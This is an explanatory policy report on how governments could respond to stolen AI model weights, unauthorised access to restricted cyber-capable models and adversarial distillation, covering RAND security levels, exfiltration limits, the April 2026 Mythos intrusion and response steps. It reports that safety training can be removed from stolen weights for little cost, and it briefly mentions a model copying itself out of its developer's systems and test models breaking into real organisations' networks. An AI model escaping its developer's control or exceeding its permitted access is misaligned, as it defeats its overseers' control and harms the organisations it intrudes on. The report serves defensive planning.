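# Government contingency planning for stolen AI model weights, unauthorised access to restricted models and distillation of cyber capabilities

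## The three ways a government can lose control of a dangerous model

Government contingency plans for dangerous AI models set out what officials will do if someone gains unauthorised access to a restricted model or copies its abilities. These models are so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that their developers limit who can use them. Control can fail in three ways: a thief copies the model's weights, an outsider breaks into the service that approved users rely on, or a rival collects enough of the model's answers to train an imitation. Each calls for a different response, mostly because a government can reverse some of these losses but not others.

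### Weights, safeguards and distillation

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its developer. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most advanced models, describes the weights as essentially a single computer file, and having that file as functionally equivalent to having trained the model. This slightly overstates the case, since a thief still needs chips to run the model, but the thief avoids the cost of training, which is hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download.

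The developer of a *restricted model* keeps the weights on its own servers, or a cloud partner's, and lets only approved organisations send requests. Because those organisations never hold the weights, the developer can revoke any organisation's access.

*Safeguards* are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor its use. The refusals are part of the weights, but the filters and monitoring run separately on the developer's side, so a stolen copy comes without them. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, found that developers had made safeguards harder to bypass but that attackers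 still succeeded at a high rate.

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers distil their own models to get smaller ones that are cheaper to run. *Adversarial distillation* is distillation that breaks the terms set by the teacher's owner, usually at large scale and through disguised accounts.

### Why cyber capability put this on government agendas

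On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described a programme of the same name in which eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic would also give access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

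By then Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious *zero-day* vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search that found it cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

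An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an *exploit*, a working method of using it. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training set it to work overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Britain's AI Security Institute also found a step up over earlier models in its own tests, according to an assessment reproduced as OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

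Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons for the limited release. They were most concerned that the model could combine partial exploits into complete attacks. A general release looked even worse because more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unfixed at the time of the announcement. Limiting access gave defenders a *head start*, the time between when a capability first exists in restricted hands and when it becomes available to attackers.

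The time before other developers catch up is short. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so any developer whose models keep getting better at programming can expect them to gain similar hacking skills. Rosen and Covino noted in their policy memo *After Mythos* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had similar abilities already, and they put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If that estimate is roughly right, a Chinese rival would gain only months by stealing or copying a model, and a contingency plan mainly needs to cover those months.

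*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the focus on restricted models obscures how much attackers can do with ordinary ones. Its example is a Chinese state-sponsored group that, by Anthropic's account, used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Later tests by Anthropic lend the argument some support. With safeguards turned off, the company's public models could also build exploits, though fewer than Mythos Preview could.

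The objection is fair, and the harm from a lost model should be measured by how much it adds to what attackers can already do. The Firefox figures suggest that in April 2026 it added a lot. The same tests also give governments reason to plan for the theft of more models, including public ones, because a thief who takes a public model's weights can run it without the safeguards that made it fit for public use.

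### The three losses compared

| | Stolen weights | Unauthorised access | Adversarial distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider obtains | A copy of the model | Use of the model on someone else's servers, and the answers it gives | A collection of answers, then a student trained on them |
| Can anyone take it back? | No, short of recovering every copy | Yes, by closing the account or the service; the answers already given are gone | The accounts, yes; the student, no |
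| How complete is the capability? | Complete | Complete while it lasts | Partial |
| Do safeguards come with it? | Only the trained refusals, which the holder can remove | Yes, though approved cyber users may have looser ones | Only those that the student's owner builds in |
| What does the outsider still need? | Enough chips to run a very large model, and engineers to set it up | A way in and a task; little skill and no chips | A base model, chips for training, skilled staff and time |
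| How is the loss likely to come to light? | Odd data traffic, an insider's report or foreign intelligence; possibly never | Account logs or a tip-off | Patterns across many accounts; later, a student that resembles the teacher |

These cases differ most in whether access can be revoked. The developer can end access at any moment, and a government may be able to make it do so. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, and the company ended up suspending it for all its customers. RUSI took the episode as proof that users abroad can lose a frontier model overnight. However, ending access only stops new requests, so an intruder who has spent a week collecting unpatched flaws would still have the list.

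Nobody can switch off weights in the same way. The best evidence comes from open-weight models. When a developer regrets a release, hosting sites can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual users. It does little against a determined user, who can find a copy elsewhere or already has one. A thief may also never publish the weights. If a foreign intelligence service keeps them to itself, there are fewer attackers to worry about than after a leak on the open internet, but also far less for anyone to notice.

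Trained refusals give little protection once a model is stolen. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments on removing them. In one, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing; in another, about a hundred examples were enough. Those models are old and small by the standards of 2026. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a stronger defence, and Bengio and colleagues report that it resists this kind of tampering about ten times better than defences added after training. But it suits a restricted cyber model badly, because approved defenders want the model for its knowledge of how software breaks.

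The claim that distillation copies only part of a model's capabilities rests mainly on the US government's assertion. In an April 2026 memo on Chinese distillation, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the copyists could not replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that he also said distilled models appear to match the originals on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and that their makers can deliberately remove security protocols. None of this establishes whether a distilled model keeps the ability to build exploits, which is what planners need to find out.

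One of these losses can lead to another. An intruder in a restricted service can save the model's answers and use them to train another model, so a loss that the developer could have ended in an hour becomes permanent if nobody notices for a month. That is a reason to make fast detection a high priority in any plan for unauthorised access, even though the remedy is simple.

A rival can also steal the research methods that make models better. RAND, an American research organisation, treats this as a separate problem from weight theft. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that methods are spread through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The two problems overlap a little, since stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

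### How often each loss has happened

According to Bengio and colleagues, there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have come to light since. A theft could still have gone unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place, or unreported, because a company that discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet. Their review cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and it records other break-ins at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems.

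At least one case of unauthorised access to a restricted model has been publicly reported. The intrusion happened in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Distillation has by far the longest record of the three. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of drawing 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Defense One, 2026). In September the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI and CISA, the country's civilian cyber defence agency, in a public advisory on the practice. The advisory named six Chinese companies and dated the campaigns back to at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. These are accusations from the injured companies and their government, but they are more specific about names and volumes than anything reported about weight theft. This difference may be due as much to ease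 of detection as to frequency, because distillation on this scale requires millions of requests to the developer's own servers, while a careful theft of weights may leave hardly any trace.

### What a contingency plan contains

The idea that stolen weights need a government plan of their own predates Mythos Preview. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) worked through a scenario in which a foreign power, probably with an insider's help, steals the weights of a powerful model from an American developer that was planning to pause further development until it had adequate safeguards. They noted that the US National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. Drawing on fields such as counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, they recommended formal plans for particular scenarios, agreed triggers for activating them, regular drills, and a clear division of labour between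 agencies.

A plan of this kind has six parts, which are easiest to see in the case of an intrusion into a restricted model. The *scenario* describes the event in enough detail to test the other parts, including who got in, through whose account and for how long. The *trigger* is the evidence that starts the response, perhaps the developer's confirmation that an unapproved user ran the model against real software. A named *decision-maker* then has to act, and needs the legal *powers* to do so, for instance to order the service suspended if the developer hesitates. The *actions* range from closing accounts to warning the makers of any software the intruder examined. In the *review* afterwards, officials compare what happened with what they had assumed and change the plan.

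Rosen and Covino propose US mechanisms for some of these parts. They want intelligence officials to develop warning indicators tied to defined responses, such as stronger export controls. They would also create an emergency council that convenes outside experts once an incident reaches a set level of severity.

Prevention aims to keep thieves out through guarded data centres, vetted staff and limits on who can access the weights. Contingency planning assumes that prevention has failed, though the same agencies often do both. For stolen weights, Wasil and colleagues argue that most of the effort should still go into prevention, because nobody can "unrelease" the weights and a government that has lost them has few options beyond negotiating with everyone who holds a copy.

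That is hard to dispute for the model they had in mind, which could speed up AI research until its makers lost control of it. It is less convincing for a model whose danger lies in hacking. Such a model does harm by exploiting flaws in particular software, which the software's makers can fix. The thief also needs enough chips to run the model at scale, and other governments can try to deny access to them. The stolen copy will keep finding new flaws for as long as someone runs it, but how many of those flaws are still exploitable when an attacker tries to use them depends partly on what defenders do after the theft.

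## Planning for stolen model weights

A plan for stolen weights should assume that the thief has a complete working copy, that weeks or months passed before anyone noticed, and that the copy no longer refuses anything. It should also allow for the theft of a model that the public has never seen.

A break-in at a developer does not always mean a loss of weights. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* says that in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had used Mythos Preview without permission, but found that nobody had taken weights. The trigger for this plan therefore has to be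 evidence about the weights themselves.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the standard reference on weight theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, national security agencies and the security industry for the report, which lists 38 *attack vectors*, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are routine, such as using stolen passwords or exploiting out-of-date software. Others include planting a job candidate, picking up the signals that computers give off, and staging an armed break-in. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 against real targets.

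RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a *security level* to match each one.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multi-factor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
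| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run more than 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

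The experts also scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. They judged eight vectors feasible for the state groups but not for any class below them. Each score is for a single operation, so an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed than the score indicates. The scores also predate models that can write exploits, which may now let a criminal group carry out attacks that RAND's experts expected only from a state.

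RAND defines each security level by the attackers a developer can probably stop. At SL3, for example, it can probably stop a crime syndicate, and the measures listed for that level are only a guide to what this takes. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

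The study covers how to prevent theft but not how to plan for its aftermath. It is mainly useful to contingency planners for judging which thieves to expect, given how well a developer protects its weights.

### What developers have in place

Most leading developers have promised to protect their weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found commitments on weight security in 11 of the 12 safety policies that developers had published by December 2025. It is harder to tell how good the protection is.

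In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It does not place itself on RAND's scale, and it declines to promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It hopes to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It has also built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, cut off from outside networks but without equally strong physical protection. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

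Outside reviewers disagree about which security level the industry has reached. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with some SL4 measures, including limits on outgoing data, although Anthropic enforces those limits through its network and SL4 calls for enforcing them in hardware. Rosen and Covino consider most frontier companies vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states, which would put those companies below SL3. Two slips at Anthropic in March 2026 lend their view some support. A misconfigured publishing system revealed Mythos Preview early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. These slips are limited evidence because neither involved weights, which a developer should guard far more closely than its website.

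On either view, a capable state could probably break in. When version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February, Anthropic conceded that the higher security requirements might be impossible for it to meet alone, according to a copy of the announcement titled *responsible scaling policy v3*. The announcement applies RAND's phrase "currently not possible" to state attackers in general, but RAND used it only for SL5. RAND described SL4, which should stop most ordinary state operations, as difficult and costly but did not call it impossible, so a government can reasonably press developers to reach it.

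### How long a theft takes

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and a thief working over a network has to get all of that out of the data centre. Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows the theft. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. At 10 megabytes a second, copying them out takes about 2.3 days. If the developer caps outgoing data at 100 kilobytes a second, it takes about 231 days.

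The extra time gives the developer more chances to notice the theft. If monitoring has a 1% chance each day of spotting the transfer (also an invented figure), the thief has a 98% chance of finishing unseen in the fast case and about a 10% chance in the slow one. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression can cut such transfers from months to days, so planners should treat 231 days as the best case.

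RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. A rough calculation makes both views plausible. At six bytes per English word, 100 kilobytes a second is about 17,000 words a second for all users combined, enough for about 340 AI agents each writing 50 words a second. A model restricted to a few dozen organisations might just manage within that limit, but a public service could not. The cap also would not stop someone carrying the weights out of the building on a storage device.

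Transferring the weights can take days or longer, so the plan needs instructions for a theft that is still under way. Someone at the developer must have authority to disconnect the servers at once, before an investigation establishes who is responsible, because an incomplete copy is worth far less than a whole one.

### What a thief can do with the weights

RAND lists only two things a thief needs to run a stolen model: computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

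A thief can train a stolen model to stop refusing harmful requests at very little cost. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for under $0.20. They used OpenAI's paid service for customising models, so OpenAI supplied the hardware. Britain's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards in minutes. Retraining a very large model would cost more, but a thief who can run one already has most of the equipment needed.

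In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee expects that a thief who studied the weights would learn the model's architecture but little else about how the developer built it. An exception would be a model trained on the developer's internal documents, because the thief could ask it about them.

A thief could also sell the weights. Banerjee considers whether other states would pay more than $100 million for a copy, but doubts it because buyers could wait if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. A thief who sold public access to the model would probably lose money, since the original developer has more chips and lower costs. These arguments hold for a general-purpose model but are weaker for one that builds exploits, because a buyer who wants to break into unpatched systems wants the capability before open-weight models catch up.

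The thief's biggest constraint is chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China has about 15%, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Gomes. China's share is easily enough to run a stolen model at scale. A smaller state or a criminal group would have to rent or smuggle chips. Smuggling happens on a large scale, and US prosecutors broke up one network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months.

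A shortage of chips limits how many targets a thief can attack at once, but does much less to prevent a single serious attack. Anthropic's search that found a 27-year-old flaw cost under $20,000, which many criminal groups could afford. A thief could also use the stolen model to train a smaller one that needs fewer chips, a method The Cipher Brief calls "take and transfer", though the smaller model would probably lose some of the original's ability. The thief also needs engineers who can spread a very large model across many machines and keep it running. This should be no obstacle for a major state but could delay a criminal group for some time.

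Stolen weights become less dangerous only as defenders use equal or better models to find the same flaws and then install the fixes. Better models can arrive quickly. By mid-July 2026, about three months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a later model in the same series. But a newer model does not make the stolen one any worse at breaking into old software, so hospitals and water companies that update their systems once a year will remain exposed for much longer than a cloud provider.

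### Different thieves need different plans

A foreign state that steals model weights will probably keep the theft secret. Banerjee notes that publishing a stolen American model would damage the state's diplomatic relations, and secrecy also preserves its advantage. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. The government may therefore never confirm the theft, and a plan that requires confirmation may never start. Suspicion alone should be enough to start modest measures, such as speeding up repairs to critical software, which officials can justify on other grounds without revealing what they know. Sanctions and covert disruption need much stronger evidence about who did it.

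Criminals are harder to deter but easier to notice. They make money by attacking many victims, and a sudden run of break-ins through previously unknown flaws would be evidence that they were using a stolen model. They also need to find computing power. For criminals, the plan should start with rapid warnings to likely victims and with the cloud companies, which can look for customers who are running an unusually large model and cannot account for it.

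If someone publishes the weights, there is nothing left to keep secret. RAND knows of at least one irreversible leak of a leading model and thinks there may have been two, citing reports on a Meta model in 2023 and on one from the French company Mistral, whose leak became public in January 2024. Leaking a restricted cyber model would be far more serious, and people would soon start adapting it. Gomes reports that by 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and users often make their own versions, including ones that fit on ordinary computers. The government would have to warn everyone at once and help defenders use the same model, since attackers would already have it.

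An insider could be working for a state or a criminal group, or could intend to publish the weights. Insiders need a separate plan because they already have access and may be able to take the weights without using the network. RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a major risk but disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, which others considered neither feasible nor justified. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets.

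Recovery is also most realistic in this case. If investigators reach the insider before the copy is passed on, they may be able to seize it, although they can rarely prove that no duplicate exists. The plan should therefore provide for involving law enforcement within hours and preserving access records before anyone confronts the suspect.

A model might also copy itself out of the developer's systems. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assesses this danger, among others, and rates the overall risk from misaligned models as low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was not convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out. The developer would still need to cut off the servers and trace the copy, but there might be no human thief to arrest or negotiate with.

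### Unreleased models and research methods

The most valuable weights may belong to a model that only its developer can use. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). thezvi reports that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. A rival could use a stolen copy to speed up its own research, which Banerjee considers one of the better reasons to steal an unreleased model.

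*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how developers also keep internal versions built without refusals for safety testing, and others that researchers have trained to misbehave. A thief who takes one of these has no safeguards to remove. Some internal versions are never fully evaluated, so if one is stolen, neither the developer nor the government may know what it can do. The essay proposes that developers list all their internal models, screen each one for risk, and protect those riskier than their best public model at roughly SL4 or above.

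Such a list should also record where the copies are. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) shows older Claude models running on Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services as well as Anthropic's own. It also describes versions for US national security users, with fewer refusals, on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where Anthropic did not monitor their use. A theft could start at any of these sites, and the company running the site may be the first to see signs of it, so the contingency plan needs a contact at each one.

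Stolen research methods require a different response. A method may fit on a page and can be passed on in conversation, so limits on outgoing data won't prevent its theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal such methods. Their experts rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The main defence they recommend is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it.

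Compartmentalisation also helps investigators work out, after a loss, what the thief could have learned and from whom. Stolen methods can do damage for longer than stolen weights because the thief can apply them to every later model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a thief who gets the latest ones can skip much of the research behind them. A rival with both the weights and the methods can start with a current model and then build its own successors, so it matters much less to that rival that the stolen copy becomes outdated.

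### Whether a stolen copy can be made useless

No known technical measure can recall a copied file. The thief's copy is on a machine that the developer does not control, and it runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot order it to delete itself. Banerjee suggests training a model to react to a secret phrase as a way to recognise a stolen copy if someone offers it to the public, but the phrase would not disable the copy.

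A developer can prepare the weights before any theft so that they work only on designated hardware. The most advanced version of this is *confidential computing*. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form, and a chip receives the key only after proving that it is genuine and is running approved software, a step called *attestation*. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine cannot read. Someone who copies the stored file gets only encrypted data. The protection fails if the attacker steals the key, takes over the approved software or breaks into the sealed area. RAND counts attacks on protected hardware among its 38 vectors.

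RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production use. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank the field's most important tasks. Putting confidential computing into practice was still a priority, ranked fourth, and designing a tamper-proof module was ranked eighth. The module would be a dedicated device that holds the weights and lets users query them without releasing them. RAND had recommended developing something similar in 2024. The experts also ranked playbooks for responding to security incidents third for cost-effectiveness, ahead of most of the work on prevention.

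A more ambitious proposal would build the checks into AI chips everywhere. Gomes outlines chips that log what they run and restrict any large job that lacks proof of authorisation. These checks might work even on a thief's own machines, whereas confidential computing at the developer's end cannot. But Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use would still run a stolen model. A state that makes its own chips could also leave the checks out.

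For now, planners should assume that stolen weights will run anywhere, unless the developer can show that the model never existed in unencrypted form outside protected hardware. This is hard to show because a thief needs only one unprotected copy, and RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, the public-facing service, and copies that other organisations run on their own premises.

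## Planning for unauthorised access to a restricted model

A developer can end unauthorised access in minutes by closing an account, so the damage depends mostly on how long the intruder has already had access. In the best-documented case, an intrusion into Mythos Preview in April 2026, the intruder had access for about two weeks.

### The April 2026 intrusion

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. The group also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). This is good evidence that the group had access, but the account of how the group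 got in and what it did with the model comes mainly from the unnamed person.

The person worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them for that job. The group guessed Mythos Preview's online address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models, which it knew from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps AI developers train models. According to a longer extract of the Bloomberg article on Slashdot, the group avoided hacking requests and asked for things like simple websites, hoping Anthropic would not notice. The person also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

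Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it still had access, or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities.

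It is also unclear when the access ended. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited Bloomberg on 23 April as reporting that the group still had access. In June, *US government suspects China-linked group accessed powerful AI model* (AI Pulse, 2026), a summary of an article in The Verge, said the access lasted two weeks. Anthropic appears to have published no findings from its investigation except that a few contractors were involved and that nobody had taken weights. The contractor, who had good reason to play the matter down, is therefore still the only source for the claim that the group never asked for exploits.

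Nothing public suggests that Anthropic noticed the group before Bloomberg asked about it. Monitoring for harmful requests would probably miss someone building simple websites. A better warning sign would have been an evaluator's account using a model that nobody had assigned to it.

A second, more serious intrusion may have occurred. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person who said that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos, and that this was partly why they issued the June export-control order. It was unclear which group it was or how it gained access. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in talks about the order. If the suspicion was correct, officials were withholding the information Anthropic needed to search its own records.

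### Where restricted access can fail

In June Anthropic added 150 organisations to the original 50 or so with access to the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Each organisation decides which of its staff may use it. David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access even in April, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable.

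The arithmetic supports Lindner. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in during a given year. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one person does so that year is about 18% with 200 people and about 86% with 2,000.

Cloud companies that host the model add another set of accounts and passwords that could be stolen. Criminals already trade logins for ordinary models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes resellers who use stolen credentials, among other methods, to offer Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Many people may therefore be using a single stolen login.

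Vendors and evaluators are a particular worry because they often work with versions that have fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet but was misconfigured. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. No outsider got into the environment, but an intruder who reached a similar one would have found a model with few safeguards against misuse.

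The Mercor breach shows that a company without access to a restricted model can still weaken the restrictions on it. Even so, guessing an address should not have been enough to reach the model. If Bloomberg's account is right, the contractor had more permissions than the work required, and Anthropic could have prevented this by approving each person separately for each model.

Another way to limit what an intruder can gain is to give users the model's results without direct access to the model. In August Anthropic began letting security companies build Mythos 5 into their products (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A customer might receive a list of suggested patches but could not ask the model for an exploit. An intruder in the customer's account would get much less than one with direct access to the model, but could still steal a valuable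 list of the company's unrepaired flaws.

### The approved-user programmes in late 2026

In April Anthropic chose a few dozen organisations to receive access, while OpenAI let defenders apply and gave more capable tools to those who passed more checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By the autumn both companies took applications and offered several levels of access.

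Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October and accepts applications from customers on any paid plan. It covers the restricted Mythos models, starting with Mythos 5.1, and recent public models with fewer cyber restrictions. Project Glasswing continues alongside it for organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic's September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), covers only one customer organisation and the uses that organisation described in its application. Anthropic monitors those uses and can withdraw the approval. Some activities stay blocked, including bulk data theft and building servers to control hacked machines.

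OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is open to individuals as well as organisations and has two tiers. Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models, and Red adds models trained for hacking work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% through Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% through Red. An intruder in a Red account is therefore a much bigger emergency than one in a Blue account, although Blue also helps users find flaws.

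OpenAI verifies users' identities, monitors their activity and requires legal undertakings. Since September it has also required individual account holders to use a hardware security key, a small device needed to log in. This should stop most thieves who have only a password. It would do little to stop an approved user from letting friends in, which is roughly what Bloomberg described. OpenAI's partners can build the models into their own products, but it-daily's *OpenAI Introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber Security Model* (2026) reports that the partners' customers do not automatically get direct access.

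### The response, step by step

The developer can carry out most of the response alone. It needs government mainly when another company refuses to help, or when the state holds the necessary information or authority.

| Step | What the developer does | Where government comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve logs | Stops routine deletion and asks the vendor and cloud host to do the same | Compels a company that refuses |
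| 2. Revoke credentials | Closes the intruder's accounts, keys and open sessions | Orders a suspension if the developer hesitates |
| 3. Isolate the vendor | Cuts the vendor's connection to every model | Checks its own links to the same vendor |
| 4. Reconstruct the use | Searches the prompts and answers | Shares intelligence about the intruder; searches classified systems |
| 5. Warn software owners | Sends each maker the flaws that the intruder may have | Reaches operators of critical systems and foreign governments |
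| 6. Resume access | Closes the gap and tests the repair | Gives approval if it ordered the suspension |

Preserving logs comes before closing the account, because an intruder who sees the account close may start wiping evidence from the vendor's machines. The developer can preserve the logs in minutes without alerting anyone. Investigators may then want to leave the account open and watch the intruder, but if the model can produce a complete exploit overnight, the risk usually outweighs what they would learn.

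The developer has to revoke the account's access to every model, given the April group's claim about other unreleased models. Moving the model to a new address would only force the intruder to guess again. The developer should then cut off the whole vendor until it knows whether the intruder acted alone. That interrupts legitimate testing, so the contract should already allow the developer to disconnect the vendor without notice and copy its records.

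Reconstruction means finding out which software the intruder asked about and what the model answered. A developer can search a very large number of transcripts and still miss incidents, so officials should treat its first all-clear as provisional. When Anthropic reviewed its own tests, it first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins by its models. In August it discovered that it had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

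The developer cannot access some records. According to SiliconANGLE, the NSA already had access to Mythos in April, and Anthropic has said that it did not monitor its models on Amazon's classified clouds. If an intrusion happened there, a government agency would have to reconstruct what happened itself.

Software owners should be warned about each flaw as soon as the developer identifies it, because waiting for the full reconstruction gives the intruder more time to exploit the first flaws found. If no transcript survives, officials have to use what they know about the intruder's aims to decide which owners to warn.

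Access can resume once the developer has explained how the intruder got in and checked whether the same route works through other vendors. A long suspension costs defenders part of their head start, so it makes sense to restore access for the most important ones first. After the June order, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

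### How long to keep the logs

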